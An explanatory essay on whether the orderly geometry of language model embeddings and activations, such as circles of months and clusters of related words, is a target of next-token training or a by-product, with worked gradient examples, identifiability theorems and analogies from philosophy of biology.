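# Is the geometry of language model representations a training target or a by-product?

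## How a language model turns text into vectors and how it is trained

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It converts the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and does all its computation on them. Two vectors can be close together or far apart, and they can point in the same direction or at right angles. The geometry of a set of vectors is the pattern of these distances and angles. In trained models this geometry is orderly. Words for related things often lie close together, and some families of words form regular shapes, although no engineer put them there. Researchers are still studying whether this order is a target of training or a by-product.

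Language models are neural networks, programs that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and add the results. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta set their values by training the model on more than 15 trillion pieces of text.

### From a sentence to a context vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Simple English gives roughly one token per word, so "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, becomes five tokens. Other languages use more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German title of twelve words. A model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and each token has a number in that list. Llama 3's vocabulary contains 128,256 tokens.

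The model uses the token's number to look up one row of a large table. This row is the token's input embedding, and it is the same whatever text surrounds the token. In the original transformer, the type of network on which nearly all current language models are based, a row had 512 entries; in large models it can have more than ten thousand. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. Some models add a second vector for the position, while others build relative position into a later step.

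Each of the five positions now has a vector, and the layers of the network go to work on it, one after another. A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which computes a weighted sum of information from this position and the earlier ones. The second comes from a feedforward network, which works on the vector at one position alone. With h for the running vector at some position and ℓ for the number of the layer:

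h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the input embedding plus everything the layers below have added. A snapshot of it at one layer and one position is an activation. (The word also covers other lists of numbers that a model computes at a layer, such as the output of attention before the addition.)

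Attention brings in information from earlier text, so the activation for a word varies with context, while its input embedding stays the same. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" could still refer to the chicken or the road, and its activation might carry aspects of both. They add that the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token near the top.

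Models stack between a dozen and roughly a hundred of these layers. A rescaling step called layer normalisation follows the last layer. The result at the final position, above the word "for", is called the context vector. This single list of numbers has to contain everything the model will use from the whole text to predict the next token.

### From a context vector to probabilities

The model has a second table, again with one vector per token. These vectors are the unembeddings. To score a candidate for the next token, the model takes the dot product of the context vector and the candidate's unembedding, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is called a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

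p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

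Each token has two vectors: an input embedding, used when the model reads the token, and an unembedding, used when the model scores it as a possible next token. The difference is clearest in a model with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a warm-up. This model applies the unembeddings directly to the input embedding, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the input embedding of "Barack" should have a large dot product with the unembedding of "Obama". The task doesn't require the two vectors for "Barack" to resemble each other.

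Some models nevertheless use a single table for both purposes, which is called weight tying. This saves parameters, and the saving is large in small models. The two tables make up over 73% of the 70 million parameters in Pythia 70M, a research model (Lopardo et al., *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). Separate tables are now more common in models with many billions of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 all have them (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026). A comparison across several models in *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that when the tables are separate, a token's two vectors end up largely at right angles to each other. A claim about "the embedding" of a word is therefore hard to assess without knowing which table it refers to.

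### The next-token loss and what a training step changes

The weights start out as random numbers, and the untrained model's predictions are worthless. Training improves them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For a language model the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss on the next token. At each position in a training text, the model computes its probabilities, and the loss is

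L = −log p(the token that actually came next)

The logarithm is the natural one. A probability of 1 for the right token gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training averages L over all positions in a batch of text.

For a small example of the whole calculation, suppose the vocabulary has three words, each vector has two entries, and the context vector after "So long and thanks for" is (2, 1).

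| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| fish | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.41. Only the probability of "all" appears in the formula, but the other two tokens also affect the loss because their logits are in the denominator of the softmax.

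An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This moves the correct token's unembedding in the direction of the context vector, by an amount proportional to one minus the token's probability, and moves every other unembedding in the opposite direction, in proportion to its own token's probability. With a step size of 0.5, far larger than anyone would use in practice, the unembedding of "all" moves from (1, 0) to about (1.33, 0.17), that of "the" to (−0.24, 0.88) and that of "fish" to (−1.09, 1.95). The same context vector now gives "all" a probability of 0.88, and the loss drops to about 0.13.

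The example changes only the unembeddings, to keep the arithmetic short. A real training step also changes the input embeddings and the weights inside every layer, so the same five words produce a different context vector the next time.

Input embeddings and unembeddings are weights, so they are stored in the model's files and a gradient step changes them directly. The model computes activations, including the context vector, each time it processes a text, and doesn't keep them afterward. This computation is called a forward pass. Training can change activations only by changing the weights that produce them. A researcher, however, can overwrite an activation during a forward pass, without changing any weights, to see how the output changes. This is called steering. So "training moved these two words closer together" can mean either that training directly edited the words' embeddings or unembeddings,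 or that the updated weights now produce closer activations for those words in particular texts.

A model gets its basic ability to predict text in this first phase, called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to examples of instructions and good responses, and then with stages that have other objectives, such as rewarding preferred answers or correct solutions. The debate about geometry mostly concerns the next-token loss.

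### Three measures of closeness

Three measures are commonly used for how close two vectors are. The dot product, which also gives the logits, grows when the vectors point in more similar directions and when either gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, so a smaller number means they are closer.

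Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and dot product can disagree even in two dimensions. *Representation Learning of Image Schema* (2022) gives an example with A = (1, 0), B = (10, 10) and C = (1, 2), in which B is nearer to A by cosine and C is nearer by Euclidean distance. If we add a fourth point, D = (2, 0), each of the three measures ranks B, C and D differently by closeness to A.

| Compared with A = (1, 0) | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
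|---|---|---|---|
| B = (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 | 13.5 |
| C = (1, 2) | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| D = (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Order, nearest first | B, D, C | D, B, C | D, C, B |

Because B is long, it ranks first by dot product and last by Euclidean distance. The dot product is an odd measure of closeness, since A has a dot product of 10 with B and only 1 with itself.

For vectors of length one, Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, and the cosine equals the dot product. Language models generally do not keep their vectors at length one. Their output depends on dot products between context vectors and unembeddings, whereas researchers looking for related words usually compare vectors of the same kind by cosine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) showed that cosines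 between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when the dot products are well defined and unique. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts this result for embeddings trained on dot products but attributes the problem to the mismatch between training objective and measure, since it vanishes once the vectors have length one. A report that two words are "close" in an ordinary language model therefore depends partly on the measure used.

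### Order among the learned vectors

Even so, order is easy to find in the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any layer processes them. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) studied these embeddings in Llama 3, T5 and Albert. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and ran a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. The communities included first names, place names, animals, car brands, colours and currencies. Numbers were also ordered. Among 203 tokens for years from 1816 to 2021, 96% were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

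The detailed figures in that study are for Albert, which learned by filling in blanked-out tokens. Only Llama 3, of the three models, learned by predicting the next token, but it showed broadly similar groupings. Some of the closeness is not about meaning. Khatir and colleagues found a stronger link with the form of the words in the smallest communities, and *Kronecker Embeddings* reports clusters by typography (how tokens look on the page) in trained models with tied and with separate tables.

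Activations also have a geometry, but seeing it takes an extra step because a word has a different activation in every text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day of the week over a set of template sentences, and the seven averages lay in calendar order around a ring. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a similar circle for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the months in a circle even in word-embedding models, which are far simpler.

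The training loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, and it has no term that rewards placing "March" near "April". Yet Jurafsky and Martin write that as the model learns to predict the next word, its embeddings also become more useful representations of what words mean in context.

Is training meant to place related words close together, or is their closeness a by-product of learning to predict the next token? Where in the model, from the input embeddings through the layers to the context vector, can we say a word's meaning lies?

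## What it means to call closeness a target or a by-product

The argument for calling closeness a by-product has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The next-token loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the token that came next.
2. So no term in the loss compares the vectors of two concepts.
3. Training does not optimise what no term in the loss mentions.
4. Therefore the closeness of related concepts is incidental.

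The first two premises are true of ordinary pretraining. Developers often add weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, but that doesn't compare concepts either. The argument depends on the third premise, which can be read in two ways. If "optimise" means "include as a term in the loss", the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats that closeness is not a term in the loss. If it means that training never pushes a model systematically towards anything the loss leaves out, the conclusion is interesting but the premise is false.

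The shortest fence that can enclose one hectare is a circle, even though roundness is not part of the goal. Similarly, a language model's training loss has no term for making verbs agree with their subjects, but training improves agreement because a model that gets it right gives more probability to the verbs that actually come next.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this pressure in two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They chose twelve properties of words, such as part of speech, and for each one trained a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads the property from the model's activations. The probe gave them the directions in activation space that carry the property. They then calculated how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in the activations,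 and what share of that sensitivity lay along the probe's directions. Their score compares this share with the share for random directions, then subtracts the same figure for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. A score above zero means that the loss is especially sensitive along directions specific to the concept. In Pythia-1B, 59% of the scores were above zero during the first 32 training steps, which is not far from chance, and 90% were above zero from step 64 onwards.

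The loss is therefore sensitive to changes along directions that don't appear in its formula, which counts against the stronger reading of the third premise. This doesn't show that training pulls related concepts together, because the measurement concerns the directions that carry a concept, not the distances between concepts. Wang and colleagues also warn against citing their score as evidence that a model uses a concept.

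### Five questions and how to test them

"Is closeness a by-product?" runs together at least five questions. Each has its own counterfactual test, a change or comparison that would settle it.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is closeness a term in the loss? | Change the distances while keeping every predicted probability the same, and see whether the loss changes. |
| Does every minimum of the loss have it? | Look for weights that reach the same lowest loss without it. |
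| Does gradient descent prefer it among equally good solutions? | Train from many random starts, with solutions of both kinds available, and see which kind turns up. |
| Would an untrained network show it? | Take the same measurement on the same network with random weights. |
| Does the model use it? | Alter the geometry inside a trained model and see whether its predictions change accordingly. |

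For the next-token loss, the answer to the first question is no. The other four remain open, and a model with two weights, x and y, shows how their answers can differ. Let the loss be (x + y − 2)². Every pair that adds up to 2 has a loss of zero, including (1, 1) and (5, −3), so the two weights don't have to be close at a minimum. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so each step of gradient descent moves them by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). The weights end up equal in the first run only because they started equal, but someone who saw only that run might conclude that training makes them equal.

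With a little weight decay, both runs end very near (1, 1), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among all pairs that add up to 2. Training now makes the weights equal, although no term in the loss compares x with y.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models. It describes a network's geometry by the dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs, and shows how to change this geometry without changing the output for any input. One way is to add a neuron whose output weight is zero. The neuron is part of the activations but doesn't affect the output, and if it is copied and scaled up enough, it can dominate the geometry.

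The examples were networks that solve XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two networks that computed the same function could have nearly uncorrelated geometries, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. If the loss depends only on outputs, networks with identical outputs have identical losses, so in this setting minimizing the loss doesn't single out one geometry. Every version of a network does have to keep at least one neuron for each feature that its function needs, but the other neurons can have much more influence on the geometry.

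Theiss and colleagues also found that the freedom disappears under certain conditions if the sum of squared weights is made as small as possible. All the versions of a network that meet this requirement share one geometry, in which each feature's weight reflects its contribution to the output. This is the two-weight example on a larger scale. Training that favoured small weights would favour this geometry under those conditions, but the result doesn't establish whether gradient descent favours small weights in a language model. There is some evidence that training favours an orderly geometry in sequence models. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training produced such a geometry even where the same architecture could fit the same data without one.

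Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is easiest for input embeddings. These start out nearly at right angles, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues note, so any strong closeness must have developed during training. Activations are harder to judge because two texts that share most of their words can produce similar activations even when the weights are random.

Whether a model uses its geometry is a separate question from how the geometry arose. A model could come to rely on a geometry that arose for some other reason, or it could have a geometry that no later layer uses. A successful probe shows only that a researcher can read the concept from the activations. Steering is a better test of whether the model uses the geometry. If the months form a circle and the model uses it, then moving an activation along the circle from "March" to "April" should shift the model's answers by one month.

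### Geometry inherited from the text

Researchers also describe these shapes as inherited from the text. On this account, the months form a circle because the way people write about months already has a circular pattern, and the model picks it up. This may well be right, but it describes where a shape comes from and is compatible with several answers to the five questions. Every good predictor might have to copy the pattern, or it might be one that gradient descent tends to pick up even though a model could predict just as well without it. In both cases, the later layers might use the shape or ignore it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) credit recent work with tracing the shapes to statistics of the data, but add that the shapes' causal role is barely understood.

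If a shape comes from the text, that rules out the explanations that it was already in the random starting weights or that the measurement method created it.

### Sober's sieve

Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *of* objects from selection *for* a property. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but only because they are small, so the selection is for small size.

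According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. In the toy, a large green ball and a small red one would show the difference, because only the red one would fall through.

Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that the theory of natural selection cannot determine which of two traits selection favours. Fodor nevertheless accepted that a sieve with round holes sorts for shape because of how it works, even when all the round marbles are red. Sober answered that nature contains such mechanisms too.

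The third premise of the by-product argument looks even weaker in light of the sieve. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, and no formula in nature has a term for dark colouring in moths or resistance to DDT in insects, yet biologists still think they have excellent evidence of selection for both. Similarly, a loss computed only from next-token probabilities doesn't settle whether closeness is like size or like colour. Closeness is like size if bringing related vectors together helps improve the predictions, and like colour if it only accompanies something else that improves them. One way to find out is to train a model whose vectors for related concepts cannot move close together, and compare its loss with that of an ordinary model.

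The comparison with gradient descent holds for this causal distinction, but not for the process itself. As Luque points out, a sieve sorts balls without changing them, whereas gradient descent changes a single set of weights at every step. It can therefore create closeness that was not there at the start. The holes in a sieve are also fixed, but the layers that take an activation as input change during training along with the layers that produce it.

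A network can come to depend on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, a 2022 paper on how networks pick out features, cites image classifiers that use the presence of fingers to detect band-aids. In the same way, a geometry that at first only accompanied good predictions could help cause them once later layers start to use it.

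### Spandrels

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, used St Mark's church in Venice as an example of a by-product. Its domes rest on round arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangle of wall, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. The triangles are there because of the arches and the dome. Artists made use of them, filling them with mosaics that fit so neatly that a visitor could think the whole design started from them. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive purpose for each one. Someone who finds a neat circle in a model's activations faces a similar temptation to assume that it was a target of training.

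A spandrel is a by-product that any dome on such arches will have in some form. No one set out to make it, but it now serves a purpose. If closeness is like this, the by-product argument is right about its origin but wrong to imply that it doesn't matter.

Closeness may be less inevitable than a spandrel, however. A builder has to put something in the corners under a dome, but the networks that Theiss and colleagues studied could change their geometry and keep their function. A spandrel is also finished before anyone decorates it, whereas the layers that might use a geometry help to form it. Once they use it, the gradient passing back through them to the layers below can strengthen it.

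### Four positions

The first main position is that closeness is incidental. A model needs the right probabilities, many arrangements of vectors can produce them, and the arrangement that a researcher happens to find has no special status. The results from Theiss and colleagues support this well, at least in small networks. The position explains regularity across models less well. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B come from different developers, yet the circle of months appears in both, which there would be no reason to expect if the arrangement were arbitrary.

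Others hold that good prediction implies the geometry. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, a 2026 paper on an artificial language, tested this with groups of synonymous tokens. The model trained on 500,000 pairs of a context and a next token, without access to the groups. How well its embeddings recovered the relations between the groups depended strongly on how closely its predictions matched the true probabilities. The model used the same embedding table for input and output (weight tying), so the result may not carry over to models with separate tables.

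*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a related finding for sequences generated by a process with a hidden state. An ideal predictor of such a sequence tracks a belief state, which summarises what the symbols so far reveal about the hidden state. The cosines between belief states inside the trained networks matched the theoretical values, whatever the architecture. Both studies show that prediction and geometry occur together in networks trained by gradient descent, but neither rules out an equally good predictor with a different geometry.

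The third position attributes the geometry to the optimiser. In many explanations of semantic geometry, two contexts get similar vectors because the tokens that can follow them overlap. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) removes this overlap by giving each context a single correct next token, and studies when semantic geometry still appears. According to its subtitle, this geometry is transient. If it appears during training and later fades, then it results from the path that gradient descent takes, and a study of only the final minimum would miss it.

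The fourth position is that the geometry is functionally required, meaning that the model couldn't do its job without it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that very little earlier work had justified a causal role for geometry in a model's outputs, and it identifies neurons in a Llama model that compute with the geometry of cyclic concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from steering experiments that geometry is "not merely incidental". Such evidence can show that a model uses its geometry, but needing it is a stronger condition. A model might fail when a researcher scrambles its circle of months, yet learn another way to handle months if retrained without the circle.

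## What the next-token loss fixes and what it leaves free

No term in the next-token loss compares the vectors of two words or two contexts, but we can see from the gradient of the loss which vectors a training step moves and in which direction.

### How a training step moves the vectors

Let h be a context vector, u_j the unembedding of token j, and p_j the probability that the model gives to that token. If token y comes next, the loss is

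L = −h·u_y + log Σ_j exp(h·u_j)

The first term is the logit of the right token with a minus sign, and the second comes from the denominator of the softmax. The derivative with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Σ_j p_j u_j − u_y

The sum is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Gradient descent steps against the derivative, so it moves the context vector towards the unembedding of the token that came next and away from that average. In the example with "So long and thanks for", the context vector is (2, 1) and the average unembedding is about (0.58, 0.42). If the next token is "all", whose unembedding is (1, 0), the context vector moves in the direction (0.42, −0.42).

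For an unembedding, the derivative is (p_j − 1)h if token j came next and p_j h if it didn't. Most contexts have several possible continuations, so it helps to average. Let q_j(x) be the share of cases in which token j follows context x, and f(x) how often that context occurs. The average derivatives are

for the vector of context x: f(x) Σ_j (p_j(x) − q_j(x)) u_j

for the unembedding of token j: Σ_x f(x) (p_j(x) − q_j(x)) h(x)

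*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) derives the same signal in matrix form. Neither formula contains a product of two context vectors or of two unembeddings. A training step moves a context vector only along unembeddings, and an unembedding only along context vectors. Two words are therefore linked only through the contexts they share, and two contexts only through words.

For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" both often follow "The shop is closed on". Early in training, a model with a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's gives every token a probability of around 1 in 128,000. That is far below how often either weekday actually follows this context, so training on it moves both unembeddings towards the context's vector. Over many such contexts, training adds nearly the same vectors to the random starting values of both unembeddings, which brings them closer together. The vectors of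 two contexts that "Monday" often follows move closer in the same way. Once the predictions match the text, the updates cancel out, whatever the distance between the two words' unembeddings.

These formulas assume that a gradient step can move each context vector freely. In a real model, the step changes weights inside the layers, which also changes the context vectors of other texts. This second link between contexts comes from the network and the implicit bias of gradient descent (its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others), not from the loss.

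The loss also corrects context vectors only coarsely. There is one error p_j − q_j per token, but a context vector usually has far fewer entries, so moving it can't correct most patterns of error. For instance, two tokens with nearly the same unembedding receive nearly the same correction. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the error signal, measured by its length, does not pass back through the output layer. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed in how many dimensions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached the 32-dimension model's final loss about 16 times sooner.

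### What models with equal predictions have in common

*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that the next-token loss, averaged over all text, equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's true next-token probabilities to the model's. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so a model that reaches the lowest possible loss must predict the true probabilities. To find out what this fixes about the model's vectors, we can ask what two models with the same probabilities must have in common.

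Roeder, Metz and Kingma answered this for the final layer in 2021, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate their theorem. Take two models whose vectors have the same number of dimensions, d, and which give every token the same probability after every text. Suppose the first model meets a spanning condition: its context vectors don't all fit into a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, and neither do the differences between its unembeddings. Then there is one invertible matrix A such that

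h(x) = A h′(x) for every text x

where h′ is the context vector in the second model. The inverse transpose of A relates the unembedding differences in the same way. This property is called linear identifiability.

The proof is short. The softmax denominator cancels when we subtract the log probability of one fixed token, token 0, from that of token j:

log p_j(x) − log p_0(x) = h(x)·(u_j − u_0)

The left side is the same in both models. Let U be the matrix whose rows are the differences u_j − u_0 for d tokens, chosen so that these differences span the space, and let U′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the other model. Then U h(x) = U′ h′(x). Because U has an inverse, h(x) = A h′(x), where A = U⁻¹U′. Only differences between unembeddings appear, because adding the same vector to all of them changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

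The spanning condition requires more tokens than dimensions, which GPT-2 easily satisfies with its vocabulary of about 50,000. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the condition. If some direction is orthogonal to all the unembedding differences, context vectors can vary along it without changing the predictions. The two models then agree, up to a linear map, only in the parts of their vectors that contribute to the logits. This version also covers models of different widths.

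The same equation also constrains the vectors within a single model. If two texts x and z have identical next-token probabilities, then U h(x) = U h(z), so h(x) = h(z), meaning the texts share one context vector. Likewise, two tokens that are equally likely after every text must share one unembedding. At its minimum, the loss therefore requires some vectors to be close, even though none of its terms measures closeness.

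Invertible matrices also keep parallel lines parallel. Marconato and colleagues use this to explain why many models share certain regularities, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have such a regularity or none do. Lengths and angles can differ between these models, because an invertible matrix can change both.

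### The same predictions with a different cosine

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens. The context "The desert is" has the vector (1, 1) and "The rainforest is" has (1, −1), so the two vectors are at right angles. Suppose we now divide the second coordinate of every context vector by ten and multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
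| "The desert is" | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| "The rainforest is" | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) |
| Unembedding of "dry" | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Unembedding of "wet" | (1, −1) | (1, −10) |
| Unembedding of "frozen" | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Logits after "The desert is" (dry, wet, frozen) | 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, −2 |
| Logits after "The rainforest is" (dry, wet, frozen) | 0, 2, −2 | 0, 2, −2 |
| Cosine between the two contexts | 0 | 0.98 |
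| Cosine between "dry" and "wet" | 0 | −0.98 |

Every prediction is the same, but the two contexts now point almost the same way, while "dry" and "wet" point in nearly opposite directions. If we instead enlarge the second coordinate for the contexts and shrink it for the unembeddings, the contexts have a cosine of −0.98. This rescaling can also change nearest neighbours. Suppose there is a third context at (4, 1). By Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbour of "The desert is" is "The rainforest is" in the original model, but it is the third context once we enlarge the second coordinate.

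Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had found the same problem in older word-embedding models such as word2vec, whose training objective depends only on products of word vectors and context vectors. Applying any invertible matrix to the word vectors preserves those products if the context vectors get the corresponding inverse transformation, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines. In d dimensions this leaves d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines, which is 2 in the example above and about 8.4 million in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Earlier researchers had raised scores on word-similarity tests by tuning an exponent used to construct the vectors. Carrington and colleagues point out that this tuning searched along one line through a huge set of solutions that are equally good under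 the training objective.

The lowest loss therefore determines when two contexts have the same representation, but not whether two different representations have a cosine similarity of 0.2 or 0.9. One response, from Park, Choe and Veitch, is to measure angles with a different inner product.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

The theorem applies only when two models make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models almost never do. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's context vectors into the other's.

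Their construction starts with a model in which all unembeddings have the same length but different directions, and each context vector is closest in direction to one of them. They build the second model by shuffling the directions among the tokens and moving each group of contexts along with its token, so that the angle between them stays the same. "Monday" might sit beside "Tuesday" in the first model and beside "pepper" in the second. They then lengthen all the unembeddings. In both models the most likely token gets almost all of the probability, so the predictions become nearly identical, although the context vectors do not change.

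In Nielsen and colleagues' simulated pair, raising the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

When the wrong answers all have negligible probability, a token's neighbours can change with little effect on the loss. The neighbours largely determine which wrong answers come second and third, and the loss hardly depends on that order. Natural text allows less rearrangement because several next tokens are often plausible. After "The shop is closed on", for example, the context vector needs a large dot product with the unembeddings of several weekdays. That rules out some arrangements, but it doesn't force the weekdays close to one another if there are many dimensions.

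Something like the shuffle also appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. "Truck" and "automobile" were neighbours in every run, but trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. Their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so they illustrate the shuffle better than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar vectors.

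A distance that counts every token equally does better. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the squared differences between two models' logits, add them up over all tokens and average over inputs. They proved that if this distance is small enough, the final vectors must be close to linear transformations of each other. KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ:

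(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With Llama 3's vocabulary, τ can't exceed 1/128,256, so the multiplier is at least 70 million and the bound, though true, is practically useless for a language model.

They tested the difference with distillation, in which one network (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In one experiment the teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of birds and also attributes such as crest colour. The students trained only on the teacher's class outputs. They then trained a linear probe on each network's final vectors to predict the attributes.

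| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 0.03 on the attributes, so the KL student named the birds as accurately as its teacher did, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about their attributes. The students trained on logits also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL student did, so part of the gap may come from how well each training run went. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models. They add that the logits of unlikely tokens can be noise, in which case copying them has little value.

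Next-token training minimises a KL divergence, as did the training of the student that lost the structure. Yet other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss, such as the early phase of training, may produce this similarity.

### The dispute over cosines, and what real training adds

Besides the next-token loss, language model training involves weight decay and normalisation layers, which control the length of activations. Both could narrow the range of geometries the loss allows, and the answer to a dispute about cosine similarity depends on how much they do.

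*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* studies linear models like those that recommend films, in which the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will like the item. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus compared two penalties. One applies to the product of the user and item tables, so it permits the rescaling in the desert example. In one extreme case, an equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, so each item is similar only to itself. The other penalty applies to each table separately, as weight decay does, and makes the cosines unique. The paper leaves open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of meaning.

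The desert example gives a reason to doubt it. The squares of all the coordinates add up to 12 in the original version and 208 in the rescaled one, so a penalty on their sum strongly favours the original. But the smallest sum that keeps the same predictions is about 10.9, and there the two contexts have a cosine of 0.27. That value depends on the penalty and the particular set of tokens as well as on the predictions, so nothing about deserts and rainforests makes it the right one. Weight decay in a language model constrains context vectors even more loosely, because it applies to the weights and affects those vectors only indirectly.

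The reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proposes keeping the item vectors at length one throughout training. This prevents the optimiser from stretching a coordinate, because stretching would change the vectors' lengths. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed the angles. The reply concedes that deep networks remain a problem, since weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation may each favour a different scaling at each layer.

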